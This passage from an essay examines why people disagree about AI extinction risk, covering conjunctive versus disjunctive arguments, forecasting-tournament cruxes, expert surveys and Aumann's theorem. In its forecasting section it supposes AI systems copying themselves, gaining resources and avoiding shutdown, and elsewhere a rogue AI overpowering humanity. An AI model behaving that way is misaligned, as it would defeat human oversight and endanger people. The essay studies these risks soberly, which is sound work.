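Soares described his own view more fully in *AGI ruin scenarios are likely (and disjunctive)*, posted under his forum name (So8res, 2022). He wrote that people kept telling him it was strange to be so confident that humanity would hit the narrow target of catastrophe, and he replied that survival was the narrow target. He listed about fifteen things that have to go right. For example, a leading company must have enough time to make its system safe, its managers must be able to tell a real solution from a fake one, and nobody must leak the technology. He put the chance of ruin within our lifetimes at over 90%.

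He recognised that he might be making the multiple stage fallacy in reverse, because a society that could solve one of these problems would probably be better at solving the others. If there is a 10% chance that people are far more capable than he thinks, and such people would have a 75% chance of surviving, then the overall chance of survival is at least 7.5%, however many problems he lists. But he thinks the connection between the problems mostly makes survival less likely, because he expects governments to handle AI as badly as he believes the United States handled Covid.

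### How a list of routes can mislead

A disjunctive argument can overstate the danger just as a conjunctive one can understate it. *disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage* describes how small overestimates add up. If ten mutually exclusive routes each have a 2% chance, the total is 20%, but someone who guesses 5% for each will get 50%. The post adds that people rarely do this sum and may just call the case disjunctive, which makes the overestimate hard to see.

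Someone may also count one route several times. AI Impacts lists ten arguments that AI threatens humanity, and notes that they often don't involve independent scenarios or evidence. One is that we will build competent agents with the wrong goals, and another is that AI will be like a second species with abilities superior to ours. A reader who gives each scenario a 10% chance of leading to catastrophe may be counting much the same event twice.

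In *Most arguments for AI Doom are either bad or weak*, Logan Zoellner deals with overlap by counting all the weak arguments as one. He ignores long lists of reasons completely, because he could write an equally long list for the other side. He gives everything else a single "bit" of evidence, a likelihood ratio of 2, which he said would take him from 13% to 30%. (Doubling the odds actually gives about 23%.)

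Zoellner also distrusts long arguments because each added detail could be false. One commenter replied that many details only clarify the claim, which doesn't fail if one of them is wrong. Another pointed out that leaving a premise unstated doesn't make an argument more likely to be true.

A route to catastrophe that looks short may contain a step that nobody has listed. Commenting on the post by Soares (So8res), titotal objected that Soares treated it as nearly certain that an early rogue AI would defeat humanity, without listing this as a premise. Rob Bensinger answered that human intelligence is far from the best possible, and gave the example of Go, where a program soon surpassed 2,500 years of human study. MIRI's *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* (2023) claims that this step could itself happen in several ways, because AI could have many advantages over people, such as speed or mathematical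 ability, and any one of several would be enough. Winning at Go is evidence that AI can surpass human ability, but much weaker evidence that it can defeat a society that can switch off computers, so this step deserves its own probability.

People who expect catastrophe may also leave out routes to safety. A commenter noted that Soares's model omits the possibilities that powerful AI is further away than he expects, that it arrives slowly, or that an early accident leads to a huge effort to prevent a worse one. Sceptics can leave things out too. One of Zoellner's readers agreed that the arguments for doom were incomplete but added that the arguments for survival were no better.

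*It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026) observes that measures against one route to catastrophe may make another more likely. For example, restricting advanced AI to governments and trusted companies might prevent misuse but make it easier for a few people to seize power. If two independent routes each have a 10% chance of leading to catastrophe, the total risk is 19%. If a restriction lowers one to 5% but raises the other to 15%, the total is still about 19%.

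### Whether intuition chooses the model

Carlsmith and Soares were looking at much the same facts, which probability theory allows them to arrange either as a chain of steps that must all hold or as many routes to catastrophe. dxu's comments suggest that a person's starting intuition determines which arrangement seems natural. Someone who finds catastrophe unlikely looks for everything that must be true for the argument to be correct and finds many steps, while someone who finds it likely looks for things that could prevent it and finds few.

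The complaints Soares received fit this idea, because his readers kept taking an argument about many obstacles to survival for one about a single unlikely way to die. Reviewers' probability estimates also give the idea some support. Open Philanthropy, the grantmaker where Carlsmith worked, requested these estimates from outside reviewers, including Ben Garfinkel, a researcher who had questioned the classic arguments for AI risk, and Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who was very worried about it.

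| Premise | Garfinkel | Carlsmith | Kokotajlo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feasible by 2070 | 30% | 65% | 77% |
| Strong incentives | 80% | 80% | 90% |
| Safe systems much harder | 15% | 40% | 75% |
| Over $1 trillion of damage | 50% | 65% | 90% |
| Humanity loses power | 30% | 40% | 95% |
| This is a catastrophe | 75% | 95% | 98% |
| Product | 0.4% | 5% | 44% |

The premises concern engineering, economics and politics, but Kokotajlo is the most worried about every one and Garfinkel is never more worried than Carlsmith. We would expect this pattern if each man's general sense of the danger influenced all his answers. Kokotajlo's overall estimate was 65%, well above the product of his probabilities for the premises, and he too mentioned the multiple stage fallacy.

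Other reviewers fit this pattern less well. The philosopher David Wallace gave only 10% to the first premise but 95% to the fourth. David Thorstad, also a philosopher, reached a total of 0.00002%, mainly because he gave two premises very low probabilities, 0.1% and 0.5%, rather than moderate ones. A single belief can also justifiably affect someone's estimates for several premises. Someone who expects very rapid progress, for instance, should think both that powerful systems will arrive soon and that people will have less time to correct mistakes.

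A model may also shape a person's intuition. Someone with no strong feelings might first meet the subject as a list of six steps, multiply their probabilities and become a sceptic. Researchers could test this by asking people for a first impression, then randomly assigning them to list either what a catastrophe requires or what survival requires. If the task changed their estimates a lot, the model would be shaping their beliefs. If they adjusted the steps until they got back to their first answer, their estimates would be driven by intuition. It would also count against the hypothesis if first impressions didn't predict which list people made when free to choose.

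Carlsmith is a partial counterexample, because he called the risk disturbing but still preferred to present it as a chain. When researchers brought concerned and sceptical forecasters together, the two groups disagreed about, among other things, how much to trust multi-step theories.

### The dispute over coherence theorems

The dispute over coherence theorems shows how the two models can make the same criticism seem decisive to one person and minor to another. An agent that prefers apples to bananas, bananas to cherries and cherries to apples will pay a penny for each swap and end up with the fruit it started with, three pence poorer. In the 1940s John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that if an agent's preferences between gambles meet a few consistency conditions, the agent chooses as if maximising the average value of some numerical score, which economists call utility.

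Yudkowsky argued that a very capable AI wouldn't waste resources as the fruit trader does, so we should expect it to act as if it maximises utility. Since money, computers and freedom from interference help with almost any goal, his argument seemed to explain why advanced AI would be dangerous by default.

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, replied in 2018 that the theorem doesn't show this much, because any behaviour maximises some utility function. A robot that only twitches maximises a function that scores twitching highest, yet it threatens no one. The philosopher Elliott Thornley later argued that an agent can avoid sure losses without meeting all the theorem's conditions. It can lack a preference between two options without valuing them equally, as long as it never accepts anything worse than an option it has already turned down.

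Suppose two readers both think it 80% likely that advanced AI will pursue long-range goals, and both put the chance of everything else needed for a catastrophe at 10%. Both therefore put the risk of catastrophe at 8%. The first relied on the theorem and would otherwise have said 30%, so when she accepts Shah's objection, her estimate of the risk falls to 3%. The second thinks that companies will build goal-directed systems because customers want AI that can finish long tasks, and that training will reward systems for getting results. He would still say 77% without the theorem, so accepting the objection lowers his estimate of the risk only to 7.7%.

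Both responses are reasonable if the people giving them have accurately described what they relied on. Carlsmith tried to write his report without assuming that AI systems maximise utility, which suggests that the worry can be justified without the theorem. But he admitted in his replies to Soares that he might have made similar assumptions anyway, and that this whole way of thinking about AI might be mistaken. He should therefore probably lower his estimate a little if the objections succeed.

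In *What power seeking theorems do not show*, Thorstad raises five challenges to a related group of theorems, which were meant to show more directly that agents with many different goals would seek power. Someone who responds by calling these theorems, too, "one indication among several" should be able to say which indications remain. This response would be more convincing if they had said before the theorems were challenged how far their estimate would fall without them.

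### When the arguments change but the conclusion doesn't

Tom Adamczewski and Garfinkel both pointed out in 2019 that arguments for AI risk had shifted. Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) had emphasized the possibility that one system would improve very suddenly and take control before anyone could react. Later writers often described a gradual loss of control to many systems, or stressed misuse and conflict between countries. A critic may wonder whether people's original reasons for worrying ever mattered if they drop those reasons and remain just as worried.

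The suspicion has some basis in Bayes' rule. Someone whose argument fails should return to her default estimate, and a new argument will restore the estimate she had before only if it is as strong as the one that failed. This could happen once by chance, but if it happens every time, she is probably looking for arguments to fit a conclusion she already holds.

Carlsmith accepted that the arguments had shifted somewhat but said that, for him and others he knew, the basic idea had stayed much the same. Advanced artificial agents would be very powerful, and if their objectives were wrong, they might have reasons to take power from humans. He had never thought this required a sudden jump in ability. Richard Ngo, who had made a similar complaint about shifting arguments in 2019, later said his views had changed.

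A conclusion can also be right even if the first explanation for it was wrong. In 1912 Alfred Wegener proposed that the continents move, but the forces he suggested were far too weak to push them. Geologists found a better explanation decades later. Wegener still had good evidence that didn't depend on his explanation, because fossils and rocks matched on opposite sides of the Atlantic. People worried about AI can likewise defend their conclusion after giving up an argument for it, if they have evidence that didn't depend on that argument.

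The same test applies to sceptics. Suppose someone used to dismiss the risk because she thought human-level AI was centuries away, and now dismisses it because she thinks such systems will be easy to control. She has also changed her argument and kept her conclusion. She may have good evidence for the new claim, but she should check that she isn't just defending the old conclusion.

### Sequence thinking and cluster thinking

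In 2014 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, described two ways of making decisions that resemble chains and routes but are not the same. In sequence thinking, a person breaks a decision into questions, makes her best guess at each, and accepts the conclusion that follows. In cluster thinking, she looks at the decision from several points of view, works out what she should do according to each, and limits the weight she gives each one based on how much she trusts it.

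For example, a donor might calculate that a grant for AI safety has a one in a million chance of saving eight billion lives. That is an average of 8,000 lives, which may be far more than the same money would save elsewhere. If she thinks in sequence, she will make the grant. If she thinks in clusters, she will also ask whether similar predictions have come true, whether sensible outsiders agree, and whether the people asking for money have done good work before. The calculation is then one consideration among several, and it can't outweigh all the others, however large the number. Karnofsky preferred cluster thinking for reaching conclusions, but thought sequence thinking was better for coming up with new ideas and showing others where they disagree.

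Both worried people and sceptics can think in sequences or in clusters. The donor who trusts her calculation is worried and thinks in sequence, while the critic who points to the many failed predictions of disaster is a sceptic who thinks in clusters. But a sceptic who multiplies ten steps to get a tiny probability is also thinking in sequence, and someone who worries because of expert warnings, strange behaviour in tests and a race between companies may be thinking in clusters.

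After setting out his six premises, Carlsmith wrote that the whole picture felt like "a very specific way things could go", and that such visions of the future are usually wrong. He also noted that most of the people he discussed AI with were worried about it, which might have biased him. He tried to allow for these doubts in his probabilities, but admitted he could do so only roughly.

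## What happened when people exchanged arguments about AI risk

Carlsmith and Soares argued in writing, and both already worried about AI. In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute arranged a longer exchange between people whose views were much further apart. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) gives the full account, and *Risk Analysis* published an article about the project, *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*, in December 2025. The project was an adversarial collaboration, like the study of political rigidity by Bowes and colleagues, but it aimed to find out why the two sides disagreed.

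Two people might still disagree for several reasons after they exchange arguments. If they didn't know each other's arguments, learning them should bring their estimates closer. If they have fixed intuitions, their estimates should hardly move even when each can state the other's case. If their views depend on group membership, their estimates should move when people on their own side change theirs. Selection can also mislead anyone studying the dispute, because people who spend years on a subject, or attend a talk about it, may be those who found it convincing at the start.

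### Eight weeks of discussion

Eleven of the 22 participants were sceptics. In the earlier Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, they had put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 below 1% and explained their forecasts well. Nine were superforecasters, people with outstanding records of predicting world events, and two were experts in relevant fields.

The other eleven were concerned about AI. They were safety researchers and general researchers who knew the subject, and the organisers expected them to put the risk of catastrophe above 10%. Most of the recommendations came from staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project, and from others in effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good.

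The sceptics spent a median of 80 hours on the project, and the concerned group spent 31. The sceptics began by reading a series of essays by Karnofsky and other material on AI risk. Both groups then debated on an online forum. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other side, and each had to summarise the other's views. Most of the sceptics also attended three one-hour sessions where they could question AI-risk experts from DeepMind, a British government research agency and Open Philanthropy.

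Everyone forecast the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. An existential catastrophe meant either human extinction or a collapse that, for at least a million years, kept the world economy below $1 trillion a year or the population below one million.

| | Sceptics before | Sceptics after | Concerned before | Concerned after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 0.10% | 0.12% | 25% | 20% |
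| Mean | 0.54% | 0.46% | 28.4% | 23.8% |
| Highest | 3% | 2% | 65% | 55% |

The gap between the medians narrowed from about 25 percentage points to about 20, nearly all because the concerned median fell. In terms of odds, though, the two groups moved by similar amounts, with the concerned median falling by a factor of 1.33 and the sceptical median rising by a factor of 1.2. They were still very far apart. Before the exchange, a sceptic at 0.10% would have needed evidence with a likelihood ratio of 333 to reach the concerned median of 25%. Afterwards, a sceptic at 0.12% would still have needed a ratio of 208 to reach 20%.

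### Why the estimates changed

Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts and none raised theirs. Three of the six said this was because of how governments and the public were responding to AI. OpenAI had just released GPT-4, and politicians were starting to take the subject seriously. One person went from 60% to 30% partly because a pause or slowdown in AI research now seemed more likely. Of the other three, one had learned more about how often other species survived the arrival of humans, one had come to expect an AI takeover that fell short of catastrophe, and one gave no reason.

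Among the sceptics, five raised their forecasts and four lowered them. Another sceptic's forecast rose only because of a typing error in the original.

The project had no comparison group of similar people who followed the news but didn't take part, so it can't show how much of the change came from the discussions. The participants' reasons are also hard to classify. One of the three who mentioned policy had simply thought harder about regulation, and the discussions may have prompted that. Still, the figures show no clear sign that eight weeks of argument had a large effect on either group.

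### Whether the two sides understood each other

Some readers of the earlier tournament thought superforecasters had never properly understood the case for AI risk. Others suspected that the experts had spent too long among people who agreed with them. To test both ideas, Rosenberg and colleagues asked every participant at the end for the three best arguments on each side.

The concerned participants described the sceptical case much as the sceptics did: many things would have to go wrong, killing everyone is hard, and the arguments for AI risk are mostly theoretical. The sceptics knew that their opponents worried about rapid progress, the difficulty of making AI safe, and companies' incentives to be careless. A concerned participant with the alias Yael summed up one of the best sceptical arguments as "Extinction looks conjunctive" and one of the best arguments for concern as "Non-extinction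 looks conjunctive". Yael recognised that extinction and survival could each require a series of steps, and still put the chance of catastrophe at 22.9%.

Rosenberg and colleagues treat this as moderate evidence against the idea that the groups disagreed because they didn't know each other's arguments, which seems about right. However, a person can state an argument accurately without feeling its force, as Fogelin found with the argument from group rights. Three concerned participants were dissatisfied with the sceptics, one sceptic was dissatisfied with the concerned group, and some on each side thought the other side had misunderstood something. The project also tested ignorance as an explanation more thoroughly for the sceptics, who had extra reading, met outside experts and worked more than twice as long as the concerned participants.

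### How the researchers scored cruxes

A crux is a question whose answer would change someone's view of the disputed claim. The participants and researchers came up with about 250 possible cruxes, nearly all about events that would or wouldn't happen by 2030. The participants gave ten-minute forecasts on 33 of these and spent about an hour on each of four more detailed questions. They estimated how likely each event was and how likely catastrophe would be if it happened. The researchers could then calculate the remaining number, because a consistent person's two possible estimates must average out to her present one:

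P(U) = P(C) × P(U if C) + [1 − P(C)] × P(U if not C)

Rosenberg and colleagues give the example of a concerned person who puts the probability of the catastrophe (U) at 25% and the probability of an event (C) at 20%. If C happens, she will lower her estimate of U to 6.2%. If it doesn't, she will raise it to 29.7%. These estimates are consistent with her current one, since 0.2 × 6.2% + 0.8 × 29.7% = 25%. C would be very good news, but she thinks it probably won't happen, which would be mildly bad news.

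The score for a crux, which they call its value of information, is the amount of uncertainty its answer should remove. A standard measure of uncertainty is entropy:

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

Entropy is 0 for someone who is certain and 1 for someone at 50%. At 25% it is 0.811. Her entropy would fall to 0.335 if the event happened, which has a 20% chance, and rise to 0.878 if it didn't, so the average would be 0.2 × 0.335 + 0.8 × 0.878, or 0.769. Learning whether the event happened would therefore remove 0.042 on average, about 5% of the original 0.811. Knowing for certain whether the catastrophe would happen would remove all of it.

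For the median concerned participant, the best question was about as informative as this one. For the median sceptic, the best question would remove about 10% of the uncertainty, though someone who puts the risk at 0.1% has little uncertainty to remove. These are low scores for questions chosen from 250 ideas. Rosenberg and colleagues knew of no other debate scored this way, so it is unclear whether 5% is unusually low.

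The table gives each group's median answers to some of the questions. For comparison, their starting medians were 25% and 0.1%.

| Event by 2030 | Concerned: chance of event | Concerned: risk if it happens | Sceptics: chance of event | Sceptics: risk if it happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testers find that AI can copy itself, gain resources and avoid shutdown | 25% | 25% | 1% | 1% |
| Three of five named AI safety researchers halve their estimates of the risk | 20% | 6% | 3% | 0.1% |
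| The median superforecaster puts extinction risk from AI at 5% or more | 30% | 28% | 5% | 1% |
| Experts agree on a theoretical solution to making AI safe | 5% | 2% | 5% | 0.1% |
| Two major powers are officially at war for a year | 11.5% | 40% | 2% | 0.2% |
| US economic growth averages at least 4% a year | 25% | 25% | 10% | 0.1% |

Economic growth, a common topic in debates about AI, made no difference to the median person's estimate of the risk in either group. Some events would have alarmed the sceptics but scored badly because the sceptics thought they were unlikely. For example, two incidents in which AI killed large and growing numbers of people would have raised their median estimate to 1.3%, but they saw only about a 0.25% chance of this happening.

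For both groups, the most informative question about the years before 2030 was whether people like themselves would change their minds. The sceptics would become about ten times as worried if superforecasters changed their minds, but a similar change among leading safety researchers would not affect how worried the median sceptic was. The concerned group gave some weight to superforecasters changing their minds and much more to safety researchers doing so.

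These answers fit the idea that group membership matters, but they don't show that anyone was conforming to a group. Someone who learns that careful colleagues have all changed their minds may reasonably infer that those colleagues saw strong new evidence. Rosenberg and colleagues think this explanation is more likely, but admit that they couldn't distinguish it from a wish to agree with one's peers. Even so, each group was treating its own experts as better judges of that evidence.

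### The best shared crux

The researchers also looked for questions whose answers would bring the two sides closer together. The best one asked whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find by the end of 2030 that the most advanced systems could copy themselves without help, acquire resources and avoid being switched off. This was the best shared question for 49 of the 121 possible pairs of one sceptic and one concerned person.

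Rosenberg and colleagues work through it for Yael and a sceptic with the alias Blake, who disagreed by 22.7 points at the start.

| | Blake | Yael | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that testers find these abilities | 15% | 31.5% | |
| Risk of catastrophe now | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 points |
| Risk if they find them | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 points |
| Risk if they don't | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 points |

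Blake and Yael would disagree more if the testers found the abilities and less if they didn't. To average over both outcomes, the researchers combined the two forecasts of the event into a single probability of about 22%. They report an expected gap of 21.48 points, 5.35% smaller than the original. The rounded figures in the table give about 21.7 points, a reduction of a little under 5%.

Even this small reduction depends on whose forecast of the event is right. If Yael's 31.5% is right, the expected gap is still 22.7 points, because a consistent person can't expect her own estimate to fall on average. If Blake's 15% is right, the expected gap drops to 20.9 points. So the question should bring them closer only to the extent that Yael is overestimating the chance of a worrying result.

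The crux is useful mainly because the concerned group would become somewhat less worried if years of progress passed without these abilities appearing. If the abilities did appear, the sceptics would become ten times as worried, but their initial concern is so low that the gap between the groups would hardly change.

Participants also disagreed about what a positive result would mean. Some concerned participants said it would reassure them a little, because it would show that testers could catch dangerous behaviour in time. The same wording may also suggest different events to different people. Someone who expects dangerous AI might imagine a system defying a government, while a sceptic might imagine a laboratory demonstration that only technically counts. If so, people's intuitions affect what they think the evidence would be before anyone has collected it.

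Each score covers one question. Nobody asked participants what they would think if several of these events happened together, and that combination might close more of the gap than any single crux. The forecasts also date from spring 2023, and participants might answer differently now.

### Near-agreement over a thousand years

The two groups agreed much more about the distant future. In its project summary, the Forecasting Research Institute reports that the concerned group gave a median 40% chance, and the sceptics 30%, that AI would cause at least one of several very bad outcomes in the next 1,000 years. These included human extinction, a 50% fall in population, and average human well-being below 4 out of 10.

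Some of these outcomes are much less severe than an existential catastrophe, so the figures don't show that the groups agreed about extinction. But they show that most of the sceptics were not relying on an intuition that AI is harmless. Several called even a 1% risk high. One thought governments should respond the same way to a 1% chance that AI would kill 60% of humanity as to a 25% chance, which makes sense if both are high enough to justify precautions.

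Timing was a large part of the disagreement. Both groups thought it about 90% likely that by 2100 AI would exceed human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically important fields. But when the researchers asked when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future, the concerned group's median answer was 2045 and the sceptics' was 2450. Some sceptics thought AI would also need strong physical abilities, or that many awkward tasks would still require people. The institute says this needs more research.

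A commenter on the summary asked whether the question about the date was meant to cover a future in which people chose to rely on AI advisers that served their interests. If participants read the question differently, its wording may explain some of the 405-year gap.

### Trust in arguments with many steps

Rosenberg and colleagues also found disagreements that went beyond AI. The sceptics tended to assume that the world changes slowly, which would make a sudden end to humanity unlikely. The concerned group started from the fact that the arrival of humans had often driven less intelligent species extinct, such as large mammals on most continents. Both are reasonable generalisations from history, but they suggest very different priors for a world with advanced AI.

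The groups also trusted different kinds of argument. The concerned participants gave more weight to theories with several logical steps, while the sceptics doubted that such theories helped much with prediction and wanted to see real systems doing dangerous things. If experts agreed on a theoretical way to make AI safe, the concerned group's median risk would fall from 25% to 2%, but the sceptics' wouldn't change. How much to trust theory is the kind of background commitment that can make a disagreement deep. This disagreement is only partly deep, though, because nearly everyone agreed that a positive result from METR would matter.

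In the question about a theoretical solution, the concerned group would also have chosen the experts who judged it, so a sceptic might ignore their verdict because he distrusts theory or because he distrusts the experts. Most sceptics were superforecasters and the concerned participants came largely from circles that worry about AI, so the project can't separate the influence of people's intuitions from that of their training and friends. It also chose people for their firm disagreement, which probably left out anyone the arguments had already moved towards the middle.

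### Whether opponents usually change their minds

Isch, Tetlock and Clark (2025), in *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, provide a comparison for this lack of movement, which might otherwise suggest that people are unusually stubborn about AI. Tetlock also worked on the AI project. They surveyed or interviewed 29 scholars who had taken part in 13 adversarial collaborations, mostly in the social sciences. The questions included whether they or their opponents had changed their beliefs.

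About 34% said yes, 24% said no, and 41% gave answers that the researchers classed as complicated. A typical complicated answer was that each theory had held in some conditions. Nobody said the results had favoured the opponent's view over their own, and five said their opponent should have changed position more.

If the two sides in these projects had judged the results impartially, some should have admitted that the results favored the other side. One explanation is motivated reasoning, and another is selection, because all 29 scholars came from projects that had ended in a publication or nearly had, and those who did badly may have been less willing to answer. One of the neutral arbiters suggested, more kindly, that the results had usually shown both sides to be partly right, so a complete change of mind would have been a mistake.

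The scholars' accounts were also self-reported, and nobody had recorded their beliefs beforehand. The AI project was better in that respect because participants wrote down their forecasts at the start and end. But most of the scholars had run an experiment that could have contradicted their beliefs. The AI forecasters had only arguments and predictions, so they had less reason to change their minds.

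### What AI experts know about the arguments

Participants in the forecasting project had plenty of time to learn the arguments, but most people who work in AI may have had much less. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 AI experts, about two thirds of them academics, on how well they knew certain ideas and how much they agreed with nine statements about AI.

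The answers fell into two clusters. People who thought future AI systems would be tools without goals of their own also tended to think that we could always turn them off and that others exaggerated the risk of catastrophe. People who expected advanced systems to develop drives for self-preservation and control tended to think researchers should worry about catastrophe. Field calls these views "AI as controllable tool" and "AI as uncontrollable agent". He identified them from which answers went together, so they describe a tendency, and many experts held a mixture of the two. For example, 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks and 43% agreed that such risks are overstated, so at least a fifth must have agreed with both.

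Many respondents didn't know the ideas behind the worry about AI, such as instrumental convergence, the tendency of agents with very different goals to pursue the same intermediate goals, like gaining resources or avoiding being switched off. Only 21% knew this idea well or fairly well, while 63% had never heard of it or had only heard the name.

People who knew less about AI safety concepts were less worried. Among people who knew about scalable oversight, which means supervising systems more capable than their supervisors, 15% agreed that we can always turn off a badly behaved AI, compared with 41% of the rest. People more familiar with instrumental convergence were less likely to think catastrophic risks are overstated, but the correlation was weak (−0.23), with familiarity accounting for only about 5% of the variation in answers.

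Field suggests that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with it. The survey is consistent with this, but scepticism could also cause the unfamiliarity. Someone who finds AI frightening has a reason to read about it, while someone who finds the idea silly may stop after one article and never learn the terms. Trammell's account of people dropping out of a debate predicts the same correlation between familiarity and worry even if the arguments are bad. Safety researchers, about 9% of the sample, also knew the terms and were much more worried than everyone else, so they may account for part of the correlation. Only about one in ten of the people Field emailed replied.

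The survey also included an experiment. Field randomly assigned each participant one of four short passages, so participants didn't choose what they read. Three were warnings by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, the technologist Bill Joy and the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner. The fourth was a magazine article about AI that didn't mention existential risk. Participants then rated the nine statements again.

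Participants drifted slightly towards concern, but no passage had a clear effect. Field thinks this resistance supports the idea that experts have settled worldviews. However, only 87 people got past the reading, about 22 for each passage, which is too few to detect anything but a large effect. Five minutes of reading also can't do much for someone who doesn't know the field. So the experiment shows that a short warning doesn't transform experts' opinions, but we can't tell whether that is because their intuitions are fixed or because the passages were short.

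### Before and after a talk at Harvard

An hour of discussion had a clearer effect on a very different audience. In March 2026 Soares gave a talk at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He spoke for about 13 minutes, then discussed the arguments for about 35 minutes with Greg Kestin, a physics teacher there, who raised objections and alternative views. The audience then asked questions. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compares the answers that 89 people gave before and after the event. Soares therefore co-wrote the study that tested his own arguments.

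Attendees chose one of seven ranges for the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power, assuming that companies went ahead largely unimpeded. The average answer, using the middle of each range, rose from 50.5% to 56.9%, which corresponds to a likelihood ratio of about 1.3. A third raised their answer, 7% lowered it and the rest stayed in the same range. The effect depended on how much people said they already knew.

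| Familiarity with the arguments | People | Raised their answer | No change | Lowered it | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 40% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 52% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 75% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 80% | 20% | −4 points |

Two of the ten self-described experts became less worried and none became more worried, but two people are too few to show a downward trend. Kestin and Soares suggest that experts were better able to appreciate the objections, such as the argument that today's systems may understand human values because they learn from human writing.

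The pattern fits the view that some people's estimates are lower because they don't know the arguments. It also fits Bayes' rule, because someone who has already taken an argument into account shouldn't change her estimate when she hears it again. But the result would be the same if discussion couldn't change experts' intuitions. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to present experts with an argument that was new to them.

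The audience had also chosen to come to an event with an alarming title. Before it began, 93% agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, compared with 70% of American voters in a 2023 poll and about 40% of Harvard undergraduates in a 2024 survey. Attendees who knew little about the subject started out about as worried as everyone else, whereas in Field's survey, experts unfamiliar with the subject were less worried. Selection is a likely reason for the difference, since a person who knows nothing about AI risk and finds it silly would probably not spend an evening hearing about it.

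Social pressure may also explain some of the rise. Although their answers were anonymous, people saw the same questions again just after hearing a speaker argue that AI could kill everyone. They rated their earlier familiarity only after the talk, so people surprised by it may have decided they had known less than they thought. There was no comparison group, and nobody surveyed the audience again later to see whether the change lasted.

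### Where podcast guests part ways

In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2025) used AI models to analyse what guests said about AI on the Lex Fridman podcast, a series of long interviews, from 2018 to March 2026. The models broke each guest's argument into premises, filled in unstated ones, and sorted them all into facts, forecasts, causes, definitions and values. Koçak and colleagues then compared optimistic and pessimistic guests, most of whom had never debated each other.

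The AI researcher Yann LeCun thinks we can manage the dangers of AI as it gradually improves. For example, he expects people's own AI assistants to block manipulative messages much as a spam filter does. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy compares keeping a superintelligence safe forever to building a perpetual motion machine, because it would mean keeping the most complex software ever written free of bugs for a century or more. Both treat human extinction as unacceptable, but they disagree about how gradually AI will improve, whether other AI systems could contain a failure, and whether past success in countering new dangers is any evidence about a danger that leaves no second chance.

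The researchers looked for root disagreements, meaning those that would remain if a pair of guests settled everything else. They compared how often each type of premise caused a root disagreement with how often guests used that type overall.

| Type of premise | Share of all premises | Share of root disagreements |
|---|---|---|
| Causes | 28.6% | 40.1% |
| Forecasts | 10.7% | 25.7% |
| Facts | 38.6% | 19.0% |
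| Values | 16.6% | 11.1% |

So guests who disagreed about existential risk mostly disagreed about how things work and what will happen. An earlier working paper, also called *Why They Disagree*, claims in its abstract that guests had no significant disagreements over moral values, which is slightly stronger than these figures support. Values mattered more in discussions of AI companions, where guests disagreed about what a genuine relationship is.

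Koçak and colleagues point out that the forecasters' project also found little moral conflict. It is encouraging that two such different methods agree, but both depend on the reasons people were willing or able to give. A guest might leave out a reason that sounded foolish, or might not know why the conclusion seemed right. The podcast study also relied on AI models to decide which premises clashed. Two human reviewers checked 200 of the extracted arguments and had no reservations about 196, but that check did not cover how the models had classified the disagreements.

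One of the main differences between the forecasters was how far they trusted a theory with many steps, and this does not obviously fit any of the five types. Two guests could accept the same premises and still draw different conclusions because one of them distrusts long arguments. Someone using the method would find no clashing premise to explain their disagreement.

The analysis also can't show whether a guest reached a conclusion because of the premises or chose the premises to fit an intuition. Koçak and colleagues sum up the dispute over existential risk as whether AI is something its makers design and can control, or something whose abilities and failures will go beyond what they can foresee. That is very close to the programmer's intuition that dxu saw in Yudkowsky. The analysis records Yampolskiy's claim that no complex software stays free of bugs as a premise, but the claim may also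 be the intuition he started with.

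## Where differing intuitions come from and how they can be tested

Someone who doesn't share Yampolskiy's intuition that complex software always fails might ask where he got it. The same question applies to the intuition that AI will turn out much like earlier technologies. Where these intuitions come from matters because two people can sometimes settle a disagreement just by telling each other their probabilities, but only if they share a prior.

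### Aumann's agreement theorem

Suppose Ann and Ben both start at 50% on whether a new AI system is dangerous. Each runs a separate test that gives the right answer 80% of the time. Ann's test indicates danger, so her probability rises to 80%, while Ben's indicates safety, so his falls to 20%. When they share these figures, each can work out the other's test result. The two results cancel out, so Ann and Ben both return to 50% without exchanging any data.

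By the end, Ann and Ben meet all three conditions of Aumann's theorem: they share a prior, they update by Bayes' rule, and their posteriors are common knowledge. Common knowledge means that Ann knows Ben's posterior, Ben knows that she knows it, she knows that he knows this, and so on without end, and the same holds for Ann's posterior. Their posteriors must therefore be equal.

To prove this, suppose it is common knowledge that Ann's probability is 70%. Then she would have reached 70% from any private information that their common knowledge leaves open. Someone with Ann's prior who had only the common knowledge would be averaging over cases that all give 70%, so she would also say 70%. If it is also common knowledge that Ben's probability is 40%, the same reasoning shows that someone with Ben's prior and only the common knowledge would say 40%. But if Ann and Ben have the same prior, these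 two hypothetical people would have the same prior and the same information, so they would have to give the same answer.

Without a shared prior, the contradiction disappears. If Ann had started at 1% and Ben at 30%, their test results would still have cancelled out, and they would have gone back to 1% and 30%, each knowing exactly what the other thought and why.

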